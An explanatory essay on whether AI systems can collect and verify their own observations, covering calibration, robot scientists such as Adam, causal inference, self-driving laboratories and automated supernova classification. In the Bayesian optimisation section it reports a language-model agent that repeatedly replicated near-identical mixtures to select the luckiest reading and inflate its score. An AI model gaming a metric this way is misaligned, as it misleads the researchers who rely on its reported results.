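# Can AI Systems Gather and Check Their Own Empirical Data?

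## What it means for a machine to make an observation

AI systems learn about the world from records of observations. A weather model learns from decades of station readings, a protein structure model from structures that laboratories determined one at a time, and a language model from text in which people described, among other things, what they had seen. For most of the field's history, people made these records, typed them in, or at least looked them over before a program used them. Laboratory robots, networked sensors and AI models that can operate software now do part of this work. Whether they could do all of it and check the results is partly an engineering question and partly an old question in the philosophy of science.

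An *observation record* is a stored statement of what somebody or something measured, where, when and with what instrument. A *human intermediary* is a person who makes, enters, alters or confirms an observation before the AI system uses it. Asking whether AI systems need human intermediaries means asking who does the physical work, who enters the record, and who confirms that it is right. The answers can differ even for ordinary equipment. *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) lists continuous glucose monitors and automated weather stations among the tools that have changed data collection. The wearer of a glucose monitor puts the sensor on, the device takes and stores each reading, and usually nobody confirms the individual values. In other cases, a robot prepares a sample and places it under a microscope, and a person counts the cells and enters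 the number. A claim that a laboratory runs "without human intervention" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these tasks it covers.

People can also be the subjects of an experiment rather than intermediaries in it. AutoRA, an open-source system that Musslick and colleagues describe, runs behavioural experiments on web platforms and needs human participants. These participants are its subjects, as yeast cells are in a yeast experiment, at least as long as the data are their behaviour and not their reports about something else.

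### The chain from choice to acceptance

An observation involves seven steps: choosing what to observe, acting, sensing, recording, interpreting, checking and accepting. Suppose a clinic keeps vaccine in a refrigerator. A person or program chooses to observe the air temperature on the middle shelf every ten minutes. Acting means putting a probe there. In an experiment, it may also mean an *intervention*, which is setting a variable on purpose, such as by turning the thermostat down, rather than recording whatever value it happens to take. The probe senses temperature through changes in its electrical resistance, and a small computer records the resistance with the time and the probe's serial number. Interpretation converts the resistance into degrees, and the degrees into a statement about the vaccine. Checking compares the reading with something else, such as a thermometer of another make.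 Acceptance is the decision to rely on the reading or to add it to a dataset for training a model.

Now suppose that the probe only drives a display, and that a nurse reads it twice a day and types the number into a form. She has taken over the reading and recording, but the choice of shelf, the probe and the conversion to degrees are unchanged. She may type 4.8 for 8.4, round to the whole degree, or copy yesterday's figure on a busy morning. The automatic logger makes none of these errors, but it will keep recording readings on schedule after the probe has slipped behind the cooling plate, a fault that a nurse who opens the door would probably notice.

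If a temperature probe reads a degree low, the display and the nurse's copy of it are both a degree low. This is a *shared error*, one common to several measurements or checkers, and repetition does not remove it. Having a nurse copy the display therefore does not provide an *independent check*, meaning a test whose likely errors differ from those of the result under test.

A machine's actions need their own record. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) gives the example of a robot that is instructed to dispense 100 microlitres but dispenses a different volume because of drift, a blockage or evaporation. He wants the record to include both the command and the physical outcome, along with the instrument's configuration and calibration status, the surroundings, the handling of the sample, the raw signal and every later transformation of that signal. This documented history,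 from instrument to final dataset, is usually called *provenance*. Few manually entered numbers have much provenance, and many automatically recorded ones also have little.

### Data, quantity and finding

The word "reading" covers several things that are worth keeping apart. The probe's resistance in ohms is raw data. A temperature of 4.1 °C is a quantity. "This refrigerator gets too warm on delivery days" is a finding about the world. King writes the relation between signal and quantity schematically as

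$$z = g(q, s, e) + \varepsilon$$

where *z* is the signal, *q* the true quantity, *s* the state of the instrument, *e* the environment and *ε* the error. The instrument delivers *z*. The user wants *q*, and has to run *g* backwards to get it, which takes some knowledge of the probe's condition and its surroundings.

That knowledge comes from *calibration*, the comparison of an instrument with a known standard so that its signal can become a quantity. The international definition, which IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) reproduce for accredited laboratories, has two steps. The laboratory establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the values that a standard provides, with the uncertainties of both, and then uses this relation to obtain a result from a new indication. For the refrigerator probe one might note its resistance in melting ice and in a few baths of known temperature,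 and fit a curve. Metrologists themselves were once loose about the difference. In the current vocabulary, a measurement result is a set of values for the thing measured together with any other relevant information; as JCGM's *2.9 measurement result* notes, the previous edition let the term mean a bare indication, an uncorrected result or a corrected one, according to context. (JCGM is the committee that maintains the vocabulary.)

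The error term can include bias as well as random noise. Instruments drift, saturate, and respond to substances they were not meant to detect, so a result can be very precise and still wrong. Averaging a thousand readings reduces the noise but not the bias.

Recording a quantity is not enough to establish a finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) follows the philosophers Jim Bogen and James Woodward in separating data from *phenomena*, the stable regularities that theories explain. It is a phenomenon that lead melts at or close to 327.5 °C. Individual thermometer readings are data, and no theory of lead predicts them, because the apparatus, the sample and the room also affect each reading. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his data included traces of his teacher A. V. Hill's footsteps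 on the stairs outside.

Investigators derive a melting point from such data by discarding outliers, averaging the rest, and estimating the remaining uncertainty, and they can make mistakes at each step. In 1912, while measuring the charge of the electron, Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop. He then calculated a charge that disagreed with his others, wrote "Won't work", and never published the result or his reason for leaving it out. Software can repeat Millikan's mistake thousands of times an hour if its designers base the threshold for outliers on the answer they expect.

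### Why every reading rests on theory

A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column. Converting that height to a patient's temperature is valid only if certain claims are true, such as that mercury expands regularly with heat and that the bulb has been in place long enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, if those claims are false, the reading loses its value as evidence, whether or not the investigator has thought about them. In this sense, all observation is *theory-laden*.

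Machine observations do not need human perception to give them a firm footing. The logical empiricists of the early twentieth century hoped to find such a footing in a basic language of observation that any observer could confirm, but most philosophers of science have since given up the search. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1969 that if equipment registered the magnitude of a quantity, its outputs would test a theory just as well as records of human perception. Hermann von Helmholtz had in effect shown this a century earlier, when he estimated the speed of a nerve impulse from the deflection of a galvanometer needle because the interval was far too short for anyone to perceive.

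Perception can be the least reliable part of an observation. In an early twentieth-century dispute about radioactive bombardment, assistants in Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes and reported them from elements where Ernest Rutherford's group saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between normal running and a condition in which no particle could reach it. The blocked condition was a *control*, a case whose correct result is known in advance, used to check whether the procedure works. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, which discredited Pettersson's data. Musslick and colleagues describe a recent parallel in studies of newborn chicks. Earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns did not hold up when automated recording removed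 the influence of the experimenter's expectations.

The argument that a human must do the sensing is therefore weak. A better argument is that a machine reading an instrument relies on theory that people worked out, though human scientists also rely on such theory when they use a thermometer without re-establishing the physics of heat themselves.

Circularity is the more serious worry, because a system that interprets its data with the model it is testing could end up confirming whatever it started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats this as a question to settle case by case. Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in fixed units, and the assumption shaped his measurements, but his experiment could still have shown that it does not. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier reported the same water levels in the same gas test, though Priestley believed he was measuring phlogiston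 and Lavoisier believed he was measuring oxygen. Gravitational-wave astronomy is a harder case, because physicists use models derived from general relativity to extract the signal. They then compare the parameters they get from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal, which could disagree if the theory failed. Each case depends on whether the data could have contradicted the assumption, and the same standard applies to software as to people.

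### From Adam to agents that run instruments

Early programs for scientific discovery were not connected to instruments. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) recounts that BACON, which searched for algebraic laws, and several similar systems relied on simulated experiments or on data that the experimenter entered. According to King, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues.

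The landmark example is Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) presented it as the first machine to have found new scientific knowledge. King led the project, so his claim that Adam was first is not neutral, but a later review, *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, also treats it as the first. Yeast contains enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Adam's software proposed candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of known genes. It then designed experiments to grow a strain lacking the candidate gene, with and without a nutrient that should matter if the guess was right, and compare it with normal yeast. Robot arms moved the plates between freezer, incubators and plate readers, which measured how much light each well blocked at least once every half hour. *Representation of research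 hypotheses* puts Adam's capacity at about 1,000 new experiments and more than 200,000 observations a day.

Adam took 6,657,024 readings of optical density (the cloudiness of a well), which went straight into a database and formed 26,495 growth curves of about 250 readings each. The readings are the data, the growth rate that the software extracts from each curve is the quantity, and "this gene encodes that enzyme" is the finding. Adam tested 20 such hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistical support for 12 that had no previous evidence.

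Adam did the physical work and entered the records independently. A technician restocked supplies and removed waste, though King and colleagues called the system "brittle" and advised keeping one nearby in case of trouble. Confirming the findings took human work. Because growth is only indirect evidence about an enzyme, the researchers purified the proteins of three genes that Adam had linked to a single enzyme and tested them by hand. The results supported all three links. The researchers also searched the literature and found strong earlier evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as unsolved cases because its database was incomplete.

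People had also contributed a good deal beforehand. According to the University of Cambridge, its biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the metabolic model and designed the basic experimental format, including the growth media and conditions.

The hypothesis that went wrong was Adam's conclusion that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase. It rested on tests with 11 nutrients, whose results were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gene's product also helps regulate metabolism through a protein kinase, which could explain the same growth pattern. Sparkes and colleagues trace the error to the background model, which did not represent kinase control, though they leave open whether the gene has both functions. The sensors worked and the records were intact, and more readings of the same kind would only have made the conclusion look firmer.

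Adam's successor Eve, which its builders reported in 2015, screened compounds for drug development. King regards Eve as the ancestor of the *self-driving laboratory*, which joins automated equipment to software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. This repeating cycle of design, execution, measurement and analysis is called a *closed loop*.

Language models were introduced into laboratories later. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and it cannot operate equipment by itself. Engineers connect it to *tools*, which are pieces of software that carry out commands the model writes and return the results as further input. An *agent* is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, through such tools or through machines. If one of the tools controls a plate reader, the agent can make a measurement, but the model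 receives only the resulting file. In 2023, a system called Coscientist used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and control the hardware. GPT-5 has since designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science Agents*, go further on the physical side. Their agents plan the experiment, operate ordinary laboratory instruments and direct a two-armed robot. Over 15 rounds the system searched for conditions that would break down a dye in waste water, by the authors' account without human intervention, and raised the share of light passing through the treated water from 82% to 99.7%. They report this as a 98.5% fall in the remaining dye. The second figure is not a measurement. It comes from the Beer–Lambert law, by which concentration is proportional to the negative logarithm of transmittance, so that the fraction of dye left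 is

$$\frac{\log 0.997}{\log 0.82} \approx 0.015$$

The calculation assumes that nothing else in the water, including the dye's breakdown products, absorbs the same light. It is also sensitive to small measurement errors when transmittance is near 100%. If the true transmittance were 99.4% instead of 99.7%, twice as much dye would remain.

### Dependence that equipment could remove, and dependence that it could not

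Musslick and colleagues distinguish *technological bounds* on automation, which concern whether a machine can do a task, from *goal-related bounds*, which concern whether anyone should want it to. Technological bounds include poor inputs, heavy computation, difficult hardware, and goals too subjective to specify for a machine. Much of the work people still did for Adam falls under hardware, and a sturdier robot would make it unnecessary. Chen and colleagues find another hardware weakness in current self-driving laboratories. The planning model cannot perceive a spill and the robot cannot reason about one, so a person has to step in.

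A stronger claim would be that some step needs a person whatever the equipment, perhaps because no system can verify its own contact with the world. But a limit shows that AI systems depend on people only if people don't share it. Musslick and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that discovery in cognitive science may be computationally intractable even with unlimited data. If they are right, the limit applies to human and robotic laboratories alike, so it gives no reason to involve a person.

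The enzyme tests that people ran by hand to check Adam's conclusions are harder to classify. They were valuable because they reached the same conclusions by a different physical method. A second robot could have run them, but somebody would still have had to judge whether its errors were different enough from Adam's for the two robots' agreement to count as evidence. Improvements in liquid handling will not show whether a machine can make that judgement too.

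## Choosing what to observe, and what supplied data cannot show

Most AI models learn from measurements that somebody else chose. A weather model that learns from station records cannot add a station on an empty stretch of coast, even if one reading from there would help a lot. Adam's software could choose its own measurements by picking which yeast strain to grow next and on which nutrients. Choosing saves effort, because a few well-chosen measurements can replace hundreds of careless ones. It also allows interventions, which can answer questions that no amount of passive recording can. A theorem supports this second advantage, but it is less relevant to whether machines depend on people than it may seem.

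### How much a measurement can teach

Statisticians can value a planned experiment by its *expected information gain*. The calculation starts from a list of hypotheses and a probability *p* for each. *Entropy* measures how open the question still is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, eight have 3 bits, and a settled question has 0. The expected information gain of an experiment *a* is the entropy now minus the expected entropy after the result, averaged over the possible results *y*:

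$$\text{EIG}(a) = H_{\text{now}} - \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, H_{\text{after } y}$$

Suppose one of eight equally likely genes encodes an enzyme, and a perfectly reliable test can show whether any chosen group of genes contains the right one. Testing a single gene gains 0.54 bits of information on average, because the result will probably be negative and rule out only one candidate. Testing four genes together gains 1 bit, because either result rules out half the candidates. Halving the remaining candidates with each test finds the gene in three tests, while testing one gene at a time can take seven.

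The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Adam's doubtful conclusion about the gene YIL033C came from a background model that left out control by protein kinases. An explanation missing from the model effectively has a probability of zero, and no result can raise it. The formula therefore assigns no value to an experiment that would have revealed the kinase.

### What passive records leave open

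Suppose a file contains records of two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. Each equals 1 half the time, and the two agree in 80% of the records. X might cause Y, with X varying at random and Y taking the same value 80% of the time, or Y might cause X in the same way. Both hypotheses predict the same table, with two ones in 40% of records, two zeros in 40%, and each kind of mismatch in 10%. A million more records would give a very precise estimate of the agreement rate but wouldn't change the odds between the hypotheses, so the expected information gain about the direction of cause is 0 bits.

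Now let the system set X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y will equal 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, forcing X does nothing to Y, which equals 1 with probability 0.5. At even prior odds, the overall chance of seeing Y = 1 is 0.65. That result raises the probability of "X causes Y" from 0.50 to 0.62, and the opposite result lowers it to 0.29. The entropies that remain are 0.961 and 0.863 bits, so the expected gain is

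$$1 - (0.65 \times 0.961 + 0.35 \times 0.863) \approx 0.07 \text{ bits}$$

One trial provides little evidence, but 20 to 25 trials will typically bring the odds to about 100 to 1. A hidden factor that drives both variables would fit the same table, and it predicts the same 0.5 as "Y causes X" when the system sets X. To tell those two explanations apart, the system would have to set Y and observe X.

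The general result is the *causal hierarchy theorem*, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021). The hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three levels of question: what one would see, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened in a given case had one acted differently. For almost all causal models, complete answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) explains that "almost all" means the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model chosen by chance is exceedingly unlikely to be one of them. More data of the same kind do not help. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves for one family of models that an information gap remains even after infinitely many passive observations.

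Passive data can reveal causes if the investigator adds assumptions. Ibeling and Icard give the example of models with no hidden common causes, in which every effect is a linear function of its causes and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Passive data is enough to learn any model in that class. If hidden common causes are possible and nothing else restricts the models, passive data never singles out the right one. An investigator who relies on the linear case therefore needs a reason from outside the data to think its assumptions hold.

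Interventions can also fail to reveal a causal effect. In an example that Ibeling and Icard take from earlier work, changing X always changes Y, but an unseen factor decides whether Y copies X or does the opposite, and each happens half the time. An experimenter who sets X to either value finds Y equal to 1 in half the cases and sees no effect. Similarly, if half the patients in a trial would die without a drug and half would recover, a drug that saved the first half and killed the second would give the same results as a sugar pill. More trials of the same design would not expose the difference, whether a robot or a physician ran them.

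### Learning from experiments that other people ran

The causal hierarchy theorem is about the kind of data, not who collected them. Suppose a technician had set X in the imaginary file by tossing a coin. The table could look the same, with 80% agreement, but it would now show that X causes Y. If Y caused X instead, the coin tosses would have kept Y from affecting X, and the two would have agreed only half the time. A sentence in the documentation about how X got its values settles the question.

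An AI system can therefore learn about causes from records of randomised trials, or of Adam's gene deletions, without operating any equipment. But it needs accurate information about how the experimenters assigned the treatments. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and the file omits this, the same numbers will give a misleading picture of its effect. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations, and many of those assumptions come from the data's provenance.

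The theorem thus does not prove that a system must act for itself. Acting lets the system run experiments that nobody has run, which matters because people's choices of experiment are biased. It also gives the system more direct knowledge of how the treatment came about, though a logged command to open a valve does not prove that the valve opened.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Many self-driving laboratories search for the best recipe rather than for causes, usually by *Bayesian optimisation*. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, apply this method to a deliberately simple task. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to a fixed total of 250 microlitres, and a plate reader measures how strongly the mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. The program tries to match the absorbances of a target mixture without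 having its recipe.

The program begins with 12 random mixtures. To the results it fits *Gaussian processes*, one for each wavelength. These are statistical models that give a predicted absorbance for every untried mixture along with an uncertainty, which is small near mixtures the robot has already tested and larger far from them. An *acquisition function* then scores the candidates. Qin and colleagues used a version of *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

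$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \text{best error so far} - \text{error}(x))\big]$$

The robot makes the highest-scoring mixture, the reader measures it, and the program refits its models and chooses again, 36 times in all.

Suppose the best error so far is 0.10. The model predicts an error of 0.09 for mixture A, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.12 for mixture B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.0100 for A and 0.0115 for B. The program picks B because it could turn out much better than the best mixture so far, although it will probably turn out worse. Unlike expected information gain, expected improvement favours experiments that might score well, whether or not they help to decide between explanations, so a program can find an excellent recipe without showing why it works.

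Qin and colleagues ran the same task with an agent built on Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. The agent received only variable names and numbers, so it could not use what it had learned about colour, but it could write and run its own analysis code. They ran one campaign of 48 mixtures per method for each of three targets, and each campaign took about four hours.

| Target | Mixtures to reach target, Bayesian | Mixtures to reach target, agent | Lowest error, Bayesian | Lowest error, agent |
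|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | not reached | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

(Errors are in units of optical density. "Reaching" a target means matching it within the reader's stated accuracy.)

The agent reached each target sooner, but its lead partly reflects how the two methods started. It reached two of the three targets within 11 mixtures, before the Bayesian program was due to make its first informed choice. The agent had started with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids, a sensible way to learn what each ingredient does, and then fitted curves. A Bayesian program with the same five opening mixtures might have narrowed the gap. One run per target is too few to settle this, and on target 2 the Bayesian program ended closer to the target. Two of the five authors co-founded the company that makes the robot, so they have a stake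 in its reliability, though not obviously in which method wins.

Once the agent had concluded that only measurement noise remained, it repeatedly made near-identical mixtures to get a better score from a favourable reading. On target 3, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. The rules allowed it, but replicates are supposed to show how much a result varies, and the agent used them to pick out the luckiest value. A dataset that kept only the best match from each campaign would therefore overstate how good the recipes were.

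### Agents compared with people

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines language models with Bayesian optimisation. The language models write the program for a Bayesian campaign, monitor it and revise it when something goes wrong, while the program makes the routine choices. There was some reason to expect a combination to work. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had reported that hybrids outperformed Bayesian optimisation alone, although in some settings a language model without the optimiser did as well as the hybrid or better.

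The main physical test used a flow-chemistry robot and a light-driven reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. The agent could vary seven things, including the catalyst, the amounts of reagent, the light intensity and the time in the reactor. Möller and colleagues compared its campaign with one that people had directed on the same robot and reaction, also using Bayesian optimisation. The agent's campaign reached a yield of 58.8% in 23 experiments, while the human-directed one reached 70.9% in 50, and 63.9% at a matched consumables budget. The agent's campaign used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less overall, even though the language models cost more to run than the chemistry. Two of its experiments gave no yield, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign.

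People therefore got the higher yield, even with equal consumables, but the agent was cheaper. The yield comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because the operator had asked for greener conditions as well as yield in its first 20 experiments. The agent pursued yield alone only in the last three, which raised its best result from 48.5% to 58.8%. Each side ran only one campaign, so luck could also explain part of the difference. The agent also had human help, since the operator sent it 69 messages over five days and a technician had to certify the layout of the vials.

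*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) directly compared chemists with a language model. A robot mixed catalysts that use light to release hydrogen from water. Afterwards the team made each side's best recipe 15 more times. The chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, with a standard deviation of 8. The best recipes from two runs of the model averaged 117 and 103, with standard deviations of 17 and 15. The chemists' lead over the better run is slightly under two standard errors, so chance might explain it, but their lead over the other run is clear. The chemists also tried more distinct recipes, 88 compared with 75 and 64. They spent nearly 35 person-hours thinking, compared with about one hour for the model, by Möller and colleagues' account.

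Some of the model's mistakes were elementary. When Yeow and colleagues restarted the campaign from the beginning 20 times, the model often counted a platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass.

Such contests assume that the agent's choices depend on the measurements. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, checked this by shuffling the results so that each experiment returned another experiment's outcome. The language models they tested performed about as well as they had with the correct results, so they were evidently choosing experiments based on what they had learned in training rather than on the measurements.

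Later findings are mixed. In gene-editing screens, *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that every language model it tested did worse without the results, which shows that the models used them. A system trained specifically for the task used them better. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) detected no advantage of repeated feedback over a single recommendation, but cautioned that this does not show the two are equal. Agents in *CausalGame* (2026), a set of games that require them to design experiments, could often escape a design that was only locally best, but they got stuck again as sampling bias or the number of options grew. The answer probably varies with the model and the task. Laboratories can test their own agents by repeating the shuffle on old data, which uses no reagents.

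### What people fix in advance

In all of these campaigns, people set the objective, the permitted variables and the budget before the first measurement. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, observe that expert knowledge usually enters Bayesian optimisation through fixed bounds, hand-designed variables and curated search spaces. They add that a person still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative.

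The colour task shows how such decisions limit discovery. For target 2, the two methods ended with mixtures that look different to the eye but have similar absorbances at the three wavelengths. Matches were judged only at those wavelengths, which were set by the plate reader's filters. The program therefore could not have detected the difference by trying other mixtures, and it could not add a fourth wavelength.

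The documents an agent reads can also influence what it chooses to measure. In the Liverpool catalysis study, Yeow and colleagues compared 20 restarts in which the model received a pack of background documents with 20 in which it had to search for itself. With the pack, it found the key earlier paper every time, and 14 of the 20 runs proposed adding the detergent SDS, which did raise hydrogen output. Without the pack, it found the paper in a quarter of the runs, and only four proposed SDS. The people who assembled the pack had influenced which mixtures the robot would measure, even though they had not named any.

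An agent may be able to recognise that its limits are too narrow. In a second physical test, Möller and colleagues asked La Agente Óptima for a mixture of ethanol and SDS whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65°. The closest it got was 67.8°, at the highest ethanol concentration the set-up allowed. It concluded that those two reagents probably could not produce the target angle and recommended changing the formulation. The inference was reasonable, but somebody else would have had to supply a new reagent.

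The droplet campaign also revealed a danger in letting results determine the next measurement. The program recorded every failed attempt as an angle of 180°, which made it look like a very poor result. One failure was a recipe with 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not make, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two more failures were feasible recipes with 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results at that stage. The experimentalist later worked out that these measurements had failed because a backlight had shifted slightly. False values like these would distort the fit even in a fixed dataset, but in a closed loop they also steer the system away from the region where new measurements would show them to be false.

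The agent found the coding mistake when it reviewed the results, and with the operator's approval it started a new campaign from the 18 valid readings. It had no information about the backlight, so it could correct how the program handled failures but not diagnose their cause.

Some of the limits are already loosening. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator asked for "greener" conditions, and the agent wrote the formula for measuring how green they were. Its formula resembled ones people had designed for earlier work on the platform. Möller and colleagues interpret this as independent convergence, though the model's training text may have included similar formulas. In a purely computational search for laser materials, the agent began with 360 candidate molecules and expanded the set to 2,592 using a rule based on its best results. All the candidates were built from published catalogues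 of fragments compiled by chemists, which allow 462,672 combinations. The operator still controlled the budget and decided when to expand the set.

Even a search with generous limits supports only certain conclusions. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that a successful run in a self-driving laboratory justifies the claim that the system met a stated target under stated conditions. A claim about mechanism needs further evidence. For the hydrogen catalysts, that could mean experiments that vary the detergent to distinguish between explanations of its effect, including some mixtures that everyone expects to perform badly. A program that scores candidates by expected improvement would be unlikely to choose those mixtures.

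## Observing through networks, telescopes and other remote instruments

AI systems have come closest to observing without a human intermediary when they use sources such as survey telescopes, weather stations and online questionnaires, because nobody has to handle a sample or type in a reading. A weather station or an online questionnaire can send its data to a program anywhere in the world. A survey telescope uses no reagents, whereas even a well-automated laboratory needs somebody to restock it.

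### Looking something up and measuring it

An agent with a web browser can learn a great deal about the current state of the world, but mostly from other people's reports. Suppose it needs the height of a river at a certain bridge, and a news article gives 3.2 metres. The journalist may have rounded the number or used yesterday's figure. Two more articles with the same number may have copied the first. An entry in a government database is probably better sourced, but it still records a measurement that somebody else arranged.

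To take a new measurement, the agent has to make an instrument interact with the river. If it can send out a drone with a laser rangefinder, it can choose where and when to measure. It can also order a second flight, or a flight over a dock of known height to check the rangefinder.

A live feed from a gauge on the bridge falls between the two. Its readings are new, and no person entered them. But the gauge would have taken the same readings without a request, and the agent cannot move it, change its settings or compare it with a standard. The agent also sees only what the operator publishes, which may be a 15-minute average or the last good value repeated after the sensor has failed. A digital signature could prove which device sent a reading, but it could not rule out mud on the device.

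### From a survey image to a spectrum

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) is a robotic survey at Palomar Observatory in California that repeatedly photographs the sky. The Bright Transient Survey uses its images to look for supernovae, or exploding stars, and tries to take a spectrum of every one that becomes bright enough. A spectrum shows how much light arrives at each wavelength, which reveals the type of explosion.

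For about five years, astronomers picked the targets by looking through candidates every night. Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*, describe a neural network that can do this instead. The full sequence has five steps:

1. The ZTF camera takes an image. Software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky and issues an alert for anything that has brightened or faded. This produces more than 100,000 alerts a night, mostly from variable stars and processing errors.
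2. A fixed filter discards most of them. About 50 new candidates a night remain, of which about seven are the bright supernovae that the survey wants.
3. BTSbot receives three small pictures of each candidate (new, old and the difference) and 25 numbers, such as how long the source has been visible. It returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. If a source's scores are high enough, software saves it to the survey's catalogue and requests a spectrum from a robotic instrument on another Palomar telescope.
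5. One program turns the detector's output into a spectrum. A second, SNIascore, tests whether it belongs to a Type Ia supernova, the commonest kind in the survey. If the result is confident, the software posts it to the public register of such discoveries.

SN 2023tyk was the first supernova to go from detection to published classification with no human action. In October 2023, BTSbot saved 296 sources, and 92.6% of them were real extragalactic transients, the class that includes supernovae. In the six weeks before BTSbot went into service, astronomers saved 266 sources, and 98.5% of them were real.

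The astronomers were therefore more accurate, but a false alarm at this stage wastes only some telescope time, and the spectrum then exposes the mistake. The spectrum is a more independent check than a second look at the pictures, because it comes from a different instrument and contains different information. If BTSbot misses a real supernova, however, it requests no spectrum, so the later steps cannot reveal the error.

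BTSbot missed no bright supernovae in its test data, but the test could count only supernovae that astronomers had already found. The training data included 4,402 sources labelled as unwanted because no astronomer had saved them. If astronomers consistently overlooked some kind of supernova, BTSbot would learn to reject it too, and the test would count those rejections as correct. Rehemtulla and colleagues think that such cases are too rare to matter, given how few bright supernovae the survey misses. A comparison with discoveries from other telescopes would test this better. In a later sample, BTSbot missed two supernovae that people had caught. One was close to the centre of a very bright galaxy, and the other was in a galaxy overlapped by two bright stars.

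The survey had also not automated every classification. About 70% of its bright supernovae are Type Ia, and Rehemtulla and colleagues expected SNIascore to classify 80–90% of those. A person would therefore still need to classify roughly two in five of the bright supernovae.

### The successors of BTSbot

By late 2025, BTSbot and SNIascore had together handled more than 200 further supernovae without human help (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025, *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*). The first such result came more than five years after the survey began and required the work of several teams.

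Automation also allows observations that people would be too slow to request. ZTF recorded the nearby supernova SN 2023ixf about 14 hours before Koichi Itagaki reported it in May 2023. An early version of BTSbot gave it a high score within minutes, but high scores did not yet trigger telescope observations. An automatic request might have produced the first spectrum about ten hours sooner, during a phase of the explosion that astronomers rarely see.

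A variant called BTSbot-nearby now searches for such cases. *The BTSbot-nearby discovery of SN 2024jlf* (2025) reports that the spectrum of a nearby supernova usually comes about a day after the first alert when people request it, and that automatic requests can cut this delay by a factor of ten. In 2025, the Swift space telescope began observing SN 2025qtt six minutes after BTSbot-nearby found it and requested the observation.

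Telescopes' capacity to detect events is growing faster than astronomers' capacity to check them. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's new survey produces around ten million alerts a night, and Rehemtulla and colleagues expect no matching growth in the supply of spectrographs. Most of the survey's discoveries will never get a spectrum, so programs will have to classify them from changes in brightness alone. Researchers have mostly developed such programs on simulated data, which lack many of the oddities of a real alert stream.

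### Choosing rocks on Mars

A phone call can wake an astronomer when a telescope on Earth needs an urgent decision, but a rover on Mars has to wait much longer for a human to decide. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and the schedules of the rover, the spacecraft and the people on Earth add further delays. For scientists to choose a rock, the rover has to finish its drive, send pictures to Earth and wait for a command.

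Since May 2016, NASA's Curiosity rover has been able to choose targets for its ChemCam instrument by itself, using software called AEGIS. ChemCam fires a laser at a rock, turns a little of it into glowing plasma and identifies the elements from the light. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes how AEGIS analyses an image from an on-board camera, finds geological features of interest, ranks them, selects one and points ChemCam at it. In an example from NASA JPL, the laboratory that developed AEGIS, the rover took a picture a few minutes after a 13-metre drive in July 2016, then chose and measured a target without anyone on Earth approving the choice.

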